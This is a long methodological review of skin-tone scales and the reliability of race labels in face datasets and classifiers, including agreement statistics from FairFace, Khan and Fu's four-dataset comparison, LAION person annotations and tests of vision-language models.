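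The sociologist Ellis Monk's skin tone scale has ten tones and is based on visible colour. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) describes it as meant to cover the range of skin tones in North and South America. The scale comes as shaded balls for people who label images and flat patches for researchers who need exact colours. The method for choosing the ten colours is not public.

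Cook and colleagues made a ten-step skin-tone scale from 2,517 skin measurements, spacing the steps evenly in lightness. They asked about 1,750 people to rate their own skin and compared the answers with readings from a calibrated device. The new scale gave more accurate ratings than the Monk Skin Tone scale.

### The individual typology angle

Researchers can also calculate a skin tone from CIELAB values, without asking anyone to choose a step. The usual measure is the individual typology angle, or ITA:

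ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

A larger individual typology angle means lighter skin. Del Bino and colleagues use the angle to divide skin color into six classes: very light (above 55°), light (41° to 55°), intermediate (28° to 41°), tan (10° to 28°), brown (−30° to 10°) and dark (below −30°).

Suppose a woman's face has L* = 60 and b* = 18 in a photograph. Her angle is arctan(10/18), or about 29°, so her skin is classed as "intermediate". With about a fifth less light, L* would fall to 55 and b* would fall slightly. Her angle would then be about 17°, and her skin would be classed as "tan".

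The woman's original values are close to the Arab average in Lu and colleagues' data. In the darker photograph, her angle falls below the Thai average. The table shows the angle calculated from each group's average colour, along with hue, a second measure explained below.

| Group | Average L* | ITA | Class | Hue angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 63.5 | 38° | Intermediate | 60° |
| Caucasian | 61.2 | 37° | Intermediate | 53° |
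| Arab | 60.2 | 30° | Intermediate | 59° |
| Chinese | 59.8 | 30° | Intermediate | 59° |
| Iraqi | 57.3 | 25° | Tan | 57° |
| Thai | 56.4 | 19° | Tan | 62° |
| Pakistani | 52.7 | 9° | Brown | 60° |
| African | 39.6 | −36° | Dark | 55° |

Each group spans several skin-tone classes. Del Bino and colleagues report that white people in France, the United States and Russia range from light to tan, and people of African descent in France and the United States from intermediate to dark. People in Japan and China are light or intermediate, while those in India and Thailand range from light to dark. The intermediate class therefore includes people from all of these groups.

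Cook and colleagues object that the formula ignores redness and that its fixed reference point, a lightness of 50, has no theoretical basis. Because of this reference point, when two people have the same lightness, the formula rates the one with yellower skin as darker if their lightness is above 50, but as lighter if it is below 50.

### Hue as a second dimension

*Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) proposes measuring the lightness and hue of skin separately. The hue angle, arctan(b*/a*), runs from 0° for pure red to 90° for pure yellow. The paper classes skin above 55° as yellow and skin below it as red.

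Hue can separate groups with similar typology angles. The Japanese and Caucasian averages are only 1° apart in typology angle but 7° apart in hue. The African and Caucasian averages are close in hue but far apart in lightness. Neither hue nor typology angle would reliably identify an individual's group, because redness and yellowness vary a lot within each group.

Thong and colleagues measured skin lightness and hue in two collections of face photographs. Skin was both light and red in 47% of the images in CelebAMask-HQ and 53% of those in FFHQ, but both dark and yellow in only 6% and 5%. Two image generators trained on FFHQ produced similar shares. Measuring lightness alone would have missed the shortage of yellower skin.

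Hue in a photograph also depends on the light, and an indoor bulb can make anyone's skin look yellower. These figures therefore describe skin colour in the photographs more accurately than people's actual skin colour. Some researchers use software to estimate skin colour from photographs. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) does this for both hue and the typology angle, but uses a proprietary model that outsiders can't easily check.

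### Labelling skin tone from photographs

*Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, March 2026) shows how far annotators agree on skin tone in everyday pictures. One annotator used the Monk scale to label 3,564 people in 42,313 images, and two others labelled 1,000 of the same people, 100 for each tone. The annotators' ten-page instructions told them not to infer anything from race or lighting.

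On average, two annotators chose the same tone for 38.8% of people. If chance agreement is 10%, kappa is about 0.32, which is low. But kappa counts a difference of one tone the same as a difference of nine, and the annotators were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. The labels are therefore good enough to compare clearly light skin with clearly dark skin, but not to compare tone 4 with tone 5.

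Annotators gave one label to each person and often had several photographs to look at, which probably helped. Matias and colleagues warn that intense light can make someone with the darkest tone on the scale look like tone 3.

SkinToneNet, a model trained on these skin-tone labels, predicted the exact tone 43% of the time for new people from the same dataset and was within one tone 87% of the time. On two other datasets, it was exactly right for only about 26% and 27% of images.

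According to a model that estimates skin tone, none of the widely used face datasets it was run on had many faces in the five darkest tones, even FairFace, which was balanced by race. The model makes errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the result is plausible. Only one of FairFace's seven categories is "Black", and the others include many light-skinned people, so balancing the dataset by race does not balance it by skin tone.

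*WIDER-FAIR*, published in June 2026, uses ethnicity labels instead of skin tone labels, partly because lighting changes apparent skin tone, as its two pictures of Barack Obama show. It also notes that European Union law protects people on the basis of racial or ethnic origin, not skin tone. That is a good reason to use ethnicity labels when testing for discrimination under that law.

The Obama pictures are weaker evidence because most annotators would recognise him and label him "Black" in any light. They might be less consistent in labelling two similar pictures of a stranger.

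*WIDER-FAIR* also doesn't show that ethnicity is easier to label than skin tone. One person labelled every image, so the dataset has no agreement score to compare with the 38.8% in *Skin Tone in the Wild*. The annotator also removed any image with a face of uncertain ethnicity or sex. As a check, the makers used a simple classifier to predict the labels from face embeddings, and it was right for most images. This suggests the annotator was consistent, but a second annotator might have set different boundaries between ethnicities.

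Which label is better depends partly on whether it should describe the person or the picture. Thong and colleagues distinguish true skin colour from apparent skin colour, which includes the effects of lighting and the camera. If a face detector found Obama in the brighter picture but missed him in the darker one, a label for apparent skin tone could explain the difference, but the ethnicity label could not, because it would be the same for both pictures.

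However, race affects how people rate skin tone. Cook and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to rate photographs of four Black and four White people, taken with three different cameras. The raters partly corrected for differences between the images, but their ratings were biased by race even after the analysis accounted for measured skin colour. The study used only eight faces, but earlier research had also found that the race people see in a grey-scale face affects how light they think it is. Telling annotators to ignore race, as Matias and colleagues did, may not fully prevent this bias.

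### Whether skin tone can replace race

Some studies use skin tone instead of race because race labels are often unavailable and privacy law restricts their use. The best-known is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru collected existing photographs of politicians from three African and three European countries and grouped them by Fitzpatrick skin type. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

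*Gender Shades* showed that the systems worked much worse for one group and led many other researchers to test for skin tone. It did not show that skin colour caused the errors. The darker-skinned politicians were mostly African and the lighter-skinned ones mostly European, so the two groups also differed on average in face shape and hair.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing the skin colour in a picture and leaving the rest of the face alone. Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues did this in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) and concluded that skin colour was not the main reason for the gap. They also cropped out the hair and found that it did not explain the gap either. Further analysis pointed to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks.

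Thong and colleagues found that skin colour affected classifiers, which tended to rate people with lighter skin as more feminine and people with redder skin as more likely to be smiling. The first tendency may come from a real but weak pattern. In *The genetic architecture of human skin pigmentation*, Bose, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) note that women generally have lighter skin than men in the same population.

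These two findings are compatible because skin colour can change some of a classifier's answers without causing most of the difference between two groups. A developer who assumed colour was the whole problem might brighten dark faces in the training images and leave most of the errors in place.

Grouping faces by skin tone can also hide differences between racial groups. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* used skin tone as an admittedly imperfect stand-in for race, but also compared results by race label. Among FairFace faces to which two models had assigned a negative emotion, such as anger or sadness, 23.4% of the White faces were actually smiling, compared with 33% of the Black faces and 35.6% of the East Asian faces.

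Dark skin can't explain the result for East Asians, whose average skin colour in Lu and colleagues' data is close to that of White people. A test that compared only light and dark skin would have put most of the White and East Asian faces in the same group and hidden the difference between them. The samples were modest, so the small gap between Black and East Asian faces means little, but both groups fared clearly worse than White faces.

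Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, tested five commercial face recognition systems on 333 volunteers who had reported their own race and gender. All five gave higher similarity scores to pairs of different people who shared a race and gender, but a commercial system that compared irises did not.

The researchers then broke each matcher's scores into patterns and checked which ones grouped people by race and gender. Those patterns accounted for an average of 10% of the variation in scores, ranging from 6% to 14% across matchers. Even small increases in similarity can matter when a system searches a large gallery. If most people in a police gallery are Black men, a Black man who isn't in it is more likely to be wrongly matched than a White woman who isn't.

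When Howard and colleagues removed the patterns linked to race and gender, the difference between groups shrank, but the matchers also became somewhat worse at telling people apart. This suggests that some of the traits matchers use to recognise individuals also lead them to rate members of the same group as similar. Because the companies keep their methods secret, the researchers could not tell whether those traits were skin colour, nose width or something else. The comparison by race also covered only Black and White volunteers, so it doesn't show whether the matchers would group South Asians with either of them, with each other, or not at all.

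## How far annotators, datasets and models agree on race

Skin colour, hair and face shape overlap between racial groups, so annotators often have to use judgement and may disagree about the same face. How often they disagree depends mainly on who is in the photograph, but also on who the annotators are and what the photograph shows besides the face.

### How observers judge photographs of strangers

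Feliciano (2016), in *Shades of Race*, compared observed race with self-identified race for 4,676 people on the dating site Match.com. All had described themselves as White, Black or Latino, alone or in combination with other races. Twenty-nine students judged race from the photographs alone, with at least seven judging each person. They could choose White, Black, Latino, Asian, "other" (which included mixed race) or "don't know".

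On average, 97% of observers chose Black for people who called themselves Black, 92% chose White for White people, and about 80% chose Latino for Latinos. Another 11% took Latinos for White and 5% for Black. Observers usually gave a single label to people who had named more than one race. On average, 77% chose only Black for people who identified as Black and Latino. Observers were more divided about people who identified as White and Latino. Of these people, 48% were seen as Latino by a clear majority of observers (over 60%) and 22% were seen as White by such a majority. The remaining 30% had no clear majority or fell under "other".

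Skin colour had the largest effect. With other features held constant, a clear majority of observers was 76 percentage points more likely to label a person Black if the person had dark rather than light skin. Medium skin raised the chance of a Latino label by 24 points. People who called themselves White had a predicted chance of over 90% that most observers would label them White, but only 63% if their skin was medium. Full lips lowered the chance of a White label by 16 points and braided or tightly curled hair lowered it by 30, while nose shape made no difference. Observers disagreed when a person's features suggested different races. People with light skin, full lips and braided or tightly curled hair had a 74% chance of being classed as ambiguous or "other", and only a 15% chance of a Black label.

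These effects may be overestimated, because the same students guessed each person's race and rated their skin. Cook and colleagues found that the race people see in a face influences how dark they think it is, so a student who had decided that a woman was Black may have rated her skin darker. Feliciano also points to an error that would make the effects look too small, since she had to widen the light and dark bands to make the analysis work. The order of the features is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

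### Clothing, hair and the observer's background

Clothing can change the race people see in a face. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) made 16 computer-generated faces and changed each one in 12 small steps from typically White to typically Black. They put half the faces in business clothes and half in a janitor's uniform, and swapped the outfits between participants. Thirty-four students then labelled each face White or Black as fast as they could. The students chose Black more often for faces in the janitor's uniform, and the effect grew as the faces became more ambiguous. A second experiment with 21 students gave the same result.

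The effect was small. The face halfway between the two ends of the scale was labelled Black by the students 60% to 70% of the time. The uniform raised this by roughly 4 percentage points in the first experiment and 6 in the second, as calculated from the published coefficients. Moving a sixth of one step along the scale would have about the same effect. Clothing would therefore hardly ever change the label of a typical face. But if people with ambiguous faces tend to dress differently in different groups within a dataset, clothing could bias their labels in a consistent direction.

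In the second experiment, Freeman and colleagues also tracked students' mouse movements as they chose an answer. When a student labelled a man in a janitor's uniform White, the mouse tended to curve slightly towards "Black" on the way. A dataset that stores one label per face doesn't record this hesitation. Most of the students in both experiments were White Americans, or at least attended an American university, so the link between a uniform and a race may differ elsewhere.

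Hair also affects how people classify racially ambiguous faces. Feliciano cites an experiment by MacLin and Malpass in which people classified ambiguous faces with curly hair as Hispanic more often than as Black.

Studies disagree on whether observers' backgrounds affect how they classify faces. In a 2002 study that Feliciano reviews, White, Asian and multiracial observers were more likely than others to place a face in their own group, but Black observers were not. All the photographs in that study showed people who looked racially ambiguous, which would make this tendency easier to detect. Melissa Herman's 2010 study of how people classify multiracial faces found no effect of the observer's background. In Feliciano's own data, observers of every background relied on skin colour in much the same way, but the share of photographs they put in each category differed with their race and gender.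 Only five of the 29 observers were men, so the evidence for a gender difference is weak.

Agreement also depends on the country. In one study, observers in Puerto Rico largely agreed about one another's race, while an older study in Brazil found much less agreement. Khan and Fu cite the sociologist Edward Telles, who found that observers in Brazil agreed more about lighter-skinned people than about darker-skinned ones. American observers, by contrast, agree most about people who call themselves Black. High agreement on Black faces therefore partly reflects American rules for classifying people, such as the one-drop rule.

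### How FairFace settled its labels

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, began with categories from the US Census Bureau and then split them where they thought groups looked "clearly distinct". They treated Latino as a race because they thought people can judge it from a face. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders after finding very few examples. The seven remaining categories therefore depend partly on which faces appeared in the source, a collection of Flickr photographs.

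Their procedure for labelling each face had five steps:

1. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose the person's race, gender and age group.
2. If at least two of them chose the same race, it became the label.
3. If all three chose differently, three new workers tried, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the face if these workers did not agree either.
4. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on the resulting labels and ran it on the same faces.
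5. They checked by hand the faces on which the model and the label differed.

Majority voting removes many careless errors, but it also hides real disagreement. Suppose 60% of all workers would call a man Middle Eastern and 40% would call him White. If three workers chosen at random vote, he has about a 65% chance of being labeled Middle Eastern and a 35% chance of being labeled White. Either label would look the same in the dataset as one that all workers would agree on.

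The rule for discarding faces removes few of the doubtful ones. If workers as a whole were evenly split among three categories for a face, the three who labeled it would all choose differently only 22% of the time. Assuming the second round also needed two matching answers, about 5% of such faces would fail both rounds, and the other 95% would stay in the dataset with an ordinary label.

The manual check probably corrected many mistakes, but only where the model disagreed with the workers. A model learns the workers' common habits, so if they usually labelled light-skinned Latinos White, it would tend to do the same and nobody would recheck those faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo don't say where the workers lived, which could matter because classification varies so much between countries.

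Later tests show which labels are hard to reproduce. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a classifier on FairFace and tested it on photographs from Twitter, news organisations and a protest collection, all labelled by other Mechanical Turk workers. The table shows its average accuracy, meaning how often it matched the workers' labels.

| Label given by workers | Classifier gave the same label |
|---|---|
| White | 93% |
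| Black | 82% |
| East Asian | 76% |
| Middle Eastern | 74% |
| Indian | 61% |
| Southeast Asian | 38% |
| Latino | 25% |

Combining East Asian and Southeast Asian into one category raised its accuracy to 88%, so most of the mistakes on Southeast Asian faces must have been confusion between the two Asian groups. A similar merger would not fix the Latino category, because people in it may resemble those in several others. These figures include both the classifier's errors and disagreement between two sets of workers, without separating the two.

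### Khan and Fu's comparison of four datasets

Datasets usually contain different faces, so their labels can't be compared directly. Khan and Fu got around this by training one classifier on each dataset and running all of them on the same faces. Each classifier stood in for the people who had labelled its dataset. If the classifier trained on FairFace labels a man White and the one trained on RFW labels him South Asian, they have probably learned different rules from their datasets.

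Khan and Fu used FairFace, RFW, BFW and LAOFIW, the dataset built from image searches for national origins. All four have versions of the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian, once FairFace's two Asian groups are combined. They aligned the faces so that the eyes were in the same position and cropped out most of the background. They then trained the same type of neural network on 80% of the faces in each dataset and kept the rest for testing.

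| Classifier trained on | Faces | People | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 800 | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 71,781 | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 9,906 | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 40,573 | 11,400 | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% | 80.8% |

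Every classifier predicted its own dataset's labels more accurately than it predicted other datasets' labels on average. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 72.2% for the BFW classifier and from 93.0% to 80.8% for the RFW classifier. The falls were smaller for FairFace (85.7% to 81.0%) and LAOFIW (80.9% to 76.5%). These accuracies are all far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four categories, so the datasets share a good deal, which Khan and Fu describe as a common core of rules.

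Repeated photographs of the same people probably account for part of the larger falls. BFW averages 25 pictures per person. If Khan and Fu chose the test images at random, nearly everyone in the BFW test images also appeared in the training images, and the classifier could score well by recognising people it had already seen. Khan and Fu suggest that repeated pictures may have made BFW and RFW easier. FairFace and LAOFIW have about one picture per person, so their classifiers did not have this advantage.

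Some datasets also contain faces that are harder to classify. The FairFace classifier predicted RFW's labels slightly better (87.0%) than FairFace's own (85.7%), but the other three classifiers all did worst on FairFace. RFW consists of celebrities, and it includes people labeled African or Caucasian only if software had classified them consistently. FairFace includes ordinary people in small and often unclear photographs. A fall in accuracy between two datasets can therefore come from harder pictures as well as from different labeling rules.

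Having more people in the training data helped more than having more images. BFW has twice as many images as LAOFIW but less than a tenth as many people, and the classifier trained on it did worse on other datasets than the one trained on LAOFIW.

### Conflicting rules or different faces

Classifiers might disagree only because each was trained on too few faces. A classifier trained without any Filipino faces would label them unreliably, even if the annotators of all four datasets would have given Filipinos the same label.

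Khan and Fu tested this by dividing each dataset into three equal parts and training a separate classifier on each part. For BFW and RFW, they kept all pictures of the same person in one part. If small samples caused the disagreement, three classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset should disagree even more than classifiers trained on whole datasets. The table gives kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, for each set of three and for the four original classifiers together.

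| Faces labelled | Thirds of BFW | Thirds of FairFace | Thirds of LAOFIW | Thirds of RFW | Four whole datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | – | 0.700 | 0.626 | 0.823 | 0.673 |
| FairFace | 0.615 | – | 0.485 | 0.689 | 0.549 |
| LAOFIW | 0.754 | 0.819 | – | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| RFW | 0.774 | 0.828 | 0.636 | – | 0.727 |

Classifiers trained on different thirds of the same dataset (BFW, FairFace or RFW) agreed with one another more than the four original classifiers did, on every set of faces. This is good evidence that sample size alone doesn't explain the original classifiers' disagreement. Even the three BFW classifiers gave fairly consistent answers, though each third of BFW contains only about 270 people.

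LAOFIW was the exception, since its three classifiers always agreed less than the original four did. It has the fewest images of any of the datasets, about 3,300 in each third, so its classifiers may have had too little training data. Its labels may also be less consistent. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets have conflicting rules for assigning race. Their test doesn't establish this, because three random parts of one dataset share the same kinds of photographs as well as the same rules. All three parts of FairFace contain Flickr photographs from the same countries, while all three parts of RFW contain celebrities. Two datasets could follow identical rules and still produce classifiers that disagree about Ethiopians, if only one dataset included Ethiopians. Dividing each dataset at random doesn't remove that difference. A more direct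 test would have the annotators of each dataset, or people recruited in the same way, label one shared set of faces.

### Agreement by category

Agreement among the four original classifiers also varied by racial category. Khan and Fu grouped the faces by the label each had in its dataset and calculated kappa for each group.

| Label in the dataset | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
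| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

On average, the classifiers agreed most about faces labelled Black and least about faces labelled White. The low average for White comes from BFW and FairFace. In LAOFIW, agreement was almost the same for White faces (0.75) as for Black faces (0.76). The figures therefore show only that some datasets include faces labelled White that other datasets' classifiers would label differently, not that White faces are always harder to classify.

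For BFW and RFW, Khan and Fu also measured how consistently the classifiers labelled each individual. A person with 25 photographs gets 100 labels from four classifiers, and scores 0.9 if 90 of those labels are White. Many people labelled Black scored close to 1, while many labelled White or South Asian scored much lower. Occasional bad photographs would not concentrate the disagreement on certain people.

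### Agreement by ethnic group

Khan and Fu collected web pictures of eight ethnic groups to see which ones were causing the disagreement. They chose two groups for each racial category, from distant parts of the same region. The pictures came from ethnic festivals, from lists of politicians and athletes, and from travel photographers who recorded each subject's ethnicity and location.

The table's last column converts kappa into the share of classifier pairs that gave a face the same label, assuming that two classifiers would agree on a quarter of faces by chance.

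| Ethnic group | Region | Faces | Kappa | Estimated pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | East Asia | 34 | 0.96 | 97% |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 27 | 0.94 | 96% |
| Gambian | West Africa | 46 | 0.89 | 92% |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 47 | 0.70 | 78% |
| Ethiopian | East Africa | 49 | 0.58 | 69% |
| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 36 | 0.49 | 62% |
| Filipino | Southeast Asia | 32 | 0.47 | 60% |
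| Balochi | Western South Asia | 27 | 0.35 | 51% |

The classifiers agreed far more about some ethnic groups than about others in the same racial category. They almost always agreed on how to label Koreans, but often disagreed about Filipinos. Likewise, they were consistent about Gambians but not Ethiopians, and about Icelanders but not Sardinians.

With only 27 to 49 faces per group, small differences mean little. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for the Baloch is about 0.15 in either direction. The gap between Ethiopians (0.58) and Bengalis (0.70) could easily be chance, but the one between Ethiopians and Gambians (0.89) probably isn't. The choice of pictures is a more serious weakness. Khan and Fu don't list the sources for each group. If most of the Baloch pictures came from travel photographers and most of the Korean ones from official portraits, differences in lighting, age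 or headwear could explain part of the gap between those two groups.

### How kappa behaves when almost everyone gets one label

Kappa can give strange results when nearly all the faces in a group belong to one category. Khan and Fu used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers, which normally estimates chance agreement from how often each label occurs in the sample. When one label dominates, chance agreement is high, as in the RAF-DB example, and there is little agreement beyond chance left to measure.

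Suppose four classifiers label 27 Icelanders, which produces 108 labels. Of these, 107 are White and one is Asian.

1. On 26 faces, all four classifiers agree. On the other face, three say White and one says Asian, so three of the six possible pairs agree.
2. Average agreement is (26 + 0.5) / 27, or 0.9815.
3. Chance agreement, calculated from the labels, is (107/108)² + (1/108)², or 0.9817.
4. Kappa is (0.9815 − 0.9817) / (1 − 0.9817), or about −0.01.

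The classifiers agree almost perfectly, yet kappa is slightly below zero. If chance agreement is instead set at one quarter, because there are four categories, kappa for the same labels is about 0.98.

The published agreement figure for Icelanders is 0.94. The usual formula, applied to the Icelanders alone, could give that result only if the classifiers had consistently put some of them in one category and some in another, which seems unlikely. Khan and Fu don't say how they calculated chance agreement, but they probably used a fixed value or pooled the labels from all the faces. If chance agreement was near one quarter, 0.94 would mean that only two or three of the 108 labels differed from the rest.

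The same applies to the kappas for racial categories, since most faces labelled Black in a dataset presumably get a Black label from the classifiers too. If Khan and Fu used the same chance value for every group, the ranking is sound and each kappa just restates the percentage of agreement. If they calculated chance separately for each group, the kappas would depend heavily on how varied the labels were, and comparing Koreans with Baloch would be misleading. Publishing how often each classifier chose each label would settle which method they used.

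### Whether high agreement is a sign of a stereotype

Khan and Fu think the datasets agree about Black faces because they all represent Black people with the same narrow range of appearances. They see no reason why Black people should be easier to identify than White people. They suggest that the datasets may draw heavily on pictures from the United States, where most people of African descent have ancestors from West or Central Africa. Such datasets would contain many people who look like Gambians and few who look like Ethiopians.

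High agreement on Black faces is weak evidence for this by itself. A simpler explanation could be that Black faces differ more from the other three groups in a four-category scheme than those groups differ from one another. Lu and colleagues' measurements suggest this is true of skin colour, since lightness separates Africans from Caucasians far better than it separates Caucasians from Japanese people. Classifiers could then agree about most Black faces even if the datasets included a wide range of them.

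The results for ethnic groups are better evidence. Taken literally, the categories would put Ethiopians and Gambians under the same label, but the classifiers agreed about Gambians and not about Ethiopians. This shows at least that the label "Black" in these datasets doesn't work equally well for everyone with origins in sub-Saharan Africa. The datasets may include too few Ethiopians, as Khan and Fu believe, or Ethiopians may resemble people from several categories so closely that no amount of data would produce agreement.

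Adding several thousand Ethiopian faces labelled Black to each dataset could help test these two explanations, though Khan and Fu did not do this. If the cause is too few examples, agreement about new Ethiopian faces should rise. If the cause is resemblance to South Asians, agreement should rise much less, or only because the classifiers start labelling some South Asians Black as well.

Their suggestion about American pictures fits RFW and BFW, which consist largely of celebrities, better than it fits FairFace. Kärkkäinen and Joo stopped collecting photographs from the United States and Europe for FairFace once they had enough White faces, so many of its Black faces probably come from other countries, though not necessarily from East Africa.

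Some of the visual cues that classifiers share are useful evidence rather than stereotypes. Among people whom the datasets labelled White, the classifiers agreed most often about those with blond hair. Khan and Fu acknowledge that blond hair is uncommon outside northern Europe, so it is good evidence for the label White. The cue becomes a problem when a dataset contains so many blond people that its classifier treats dark-haired Sardinians as doubtful cases.

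Khan and Fu also see low agreement as a problem, because progress on one dataset may then not carry over to another. Their objections to high and low agreement are both reasonable, but together they mean that no value of kappa would count in favour of the categories. The large differences between ethnic groups within one category are more informative than whether the category's average is high or low.

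### How agreement filters select typical faces

Models now assign race labels to collections too large for people to label. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, published in October 2025, describes a classifier that labeled about 200 million pictures of people cropped from web images. Its training set included only pictures for which a caption word and three vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, all indicated the same category.

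The researchers asked for each label only when a model was sure, and offered "unclear" as an option. The question described South Asians as "Indian, Pakistani, or Bangladeshi" and East Asians as people "such as Chinese, Japanese, or Korean". The researchers took 25,000 confirmed pictures per category, including nearly all of the 26,809 confirmed pictures of Latinos.

Requiring three models to agree removes many wrong labels, but it also removes people who look unusual for their group. Suppose half of the Latino candidates look typical enough that each model recognises them as Latino 90% of the time, while each model recognises the other half only 30% of the time. If the models make their mistakes independently, all three will confirm 73% of the first half and 3% of the second, so the less typical people will make up under 4% of the confirmed pictures. If the models always make the same mistakes,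 that share will be 25%.

The Naga woman from Northeast India would probably drop out of the training data in the same way. A caption that mentioned India would make her a candidate for the South Asian label, but the researchers would exclude her picture if even one of the models labeled her East Asian. The classifier would then have to label people like her without having trained on any pictures of them labeled South Asian.

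The researchers tried to balance the selected pictures by caption word and gender so that one country would not dominate a category. This probably increased the number of countries represented, but the people from each country still had to look typical enough for three models. That is less of a problem here than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers wanted to find out which stereotypes models learn from web images, and they state that their labels describe perceived appearance and not identity.

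The filter makes the finished classifier look more accurate than it is on ordinary pictures. On test images chosen the same way as the training images, it matched the confirmed label 87% of the time. Latino was one of its best categories, at 91%, but the Latino test images were drawn only from the fewer than 3% of candidates that the three models had confirmed. The classifier did worse on Southeast Asians (84%), whom it often confused with East Asians.

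### People and classifiers compared

The researchers also had two people label 648 of the classifier's pictures, chosen to cover its different race and gender labels. Average kappa between the people and the classifier was 0.638, and kappa between the two people was 0.654. The classifier therefore agreed with the people, on average, about as much as they agreed with each other.

This is a fair result for the classifier, but it reflects the difficulty of the task more than accuracy. The two annotators often disagreed about which faces were White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about which were East Asian or Southeast Asian. With only two annotators, one person's unusual habits could change the score considerably. The LAION researchers say the two agreed more than annotators in other studies because the team had used the classifier's labels to choose the pictures. On a random sample of web images,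 both kappas might be lower.

The classifier used "unclear" more often than the people did. It gave that label to more than half of the 200 million pictures, which is sensible if the person is tiny or facing away. In the test set, it also labeled White people "unclear" more often than others. By the classifier's count, White people make up about 28% of all the pictures, but the researchers think the true share is higher. A classifier can therefore distort a count of racial groups if it uses "unclear" more often for one group than another.

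### Vision-language models on Southeast Asian faces

*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, September 2026) tested models by asking them directly for a person's race, with FairFace's seven categories as options. The test used 1,988 FairFace faces, with equal numbers for each combination of race and gender. Atabuzzaman and Thomas ran it once with a tight crop around the face and once with a looser crop that left some background.

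With the tight crop, LLaVA-1.5-7B labelled 73% of the Southeast Asian faces as East Asian, and LaViDa-Dream labelled 84% that way. The table shows how often these and other models matched FairFace's label, with the tight crop first and the loose crop second.

| Model | Southeast Asian | Latino | All seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8% / 20% | 24% / 52% | 56% / 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36% / 51% | 21% / 39% | 63% / 68% |
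| InternVL2.5-8B | 19% / 42% | 50% / 54% | 62% / 69% |
| Dream-VL | 32% / 36% | 43% / 52% | 64% / 68% |
| LaViDa-Dream | 5% / 5% | 1% / 12% | 41% / 49% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | 1% / 23% | 0% / 6% | 41% / 51% |

All of these are small models, and LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so the figures don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do. They still matter because researchers who need millions of labels often choose small models to save money. The LAION researchers used three such models, including a successor to LLaVA-1.5. If the successor also tends to mistake Southeast Asians for East Asians, their training images would include only the Southeast Asians it did not mislabel this way.

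Labelling a Filipino woman East Asian is a mistake only if the scheme separates East Asian from Southeast Asian. Khan and Fu combined the two, and under their scheme LLaVA-1.5 would have labelled roughly 81% of the Southeast Asian faces correctly and LaViDa-Dream about 89%. Much of LLaVA-1.5's error on these faces therefore comes from confusing two neighbouring categories, and human annotators also disagree about the boundary between them.

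LaViDa-Dream also chose East Asian for 63% of the Latino faces, 44% of the Middle Eastern ones and 34% of the White ones. LaViDa-LLaDA, which has the same image-processing component and training process but a different language model, more often chose Indian or White for Latinos. Atabuzzaman and Thomas argue that ambiguous labels can't explain why two such similar models make different mistakes. They are probably right, but all these scores only measure agreement with FairFace's labels, which record the majority view of a few online workers.

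The looser crop raised overall accuracy for every model in the table, so the models were using something besides the face. Background can be evidence of where someone is, much as students in Freeman and colleagues' experiments took a uniform as a cue to race. It can also mislead them. With the looser crop, LLaVA-1.5's agreement with the labels rose from 24% to 52% for Latino faces but fell from 80% to 62% for White faces.

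## What broad labels hide in error rates and diversity counts

An error rate for a racial group would be an average over people whose own rates may differ widely, even if annotators and models agreed on every label. The average also depends on which members of the group the researchers tested.

### How the choice of people changes a group's rate

In this invented example, a racial label covers three ethnic groups, A, B and C. A face recognition system wrongly matches 1% of people in A to a stranger, 3% in B and 6% in C. Two laboratories each test 1,000 people with this label.

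| Ethnic group | False-positive rate | People in test 1 | False positives | People in test 2 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 700 | 7 | 300 | 3 |
| B | 3% | 200 | 6 | 400 | 12 |
| C | 6% | 100 | 6 | 300 | 18 |
| All | | 1,000 | 19 (1.9%) | 1,000 | 33 (3.3%) |

The system and the label are the same in both tests, but the second laboratory reports an error rate more than 70% higher. The group's rate is an average of the rates for each ethnic group within it, weighted by their shares of the sample, so it could be anywhere from 1% to 6% depending on who is tested. Testing more people in the same proportions would not change the result.

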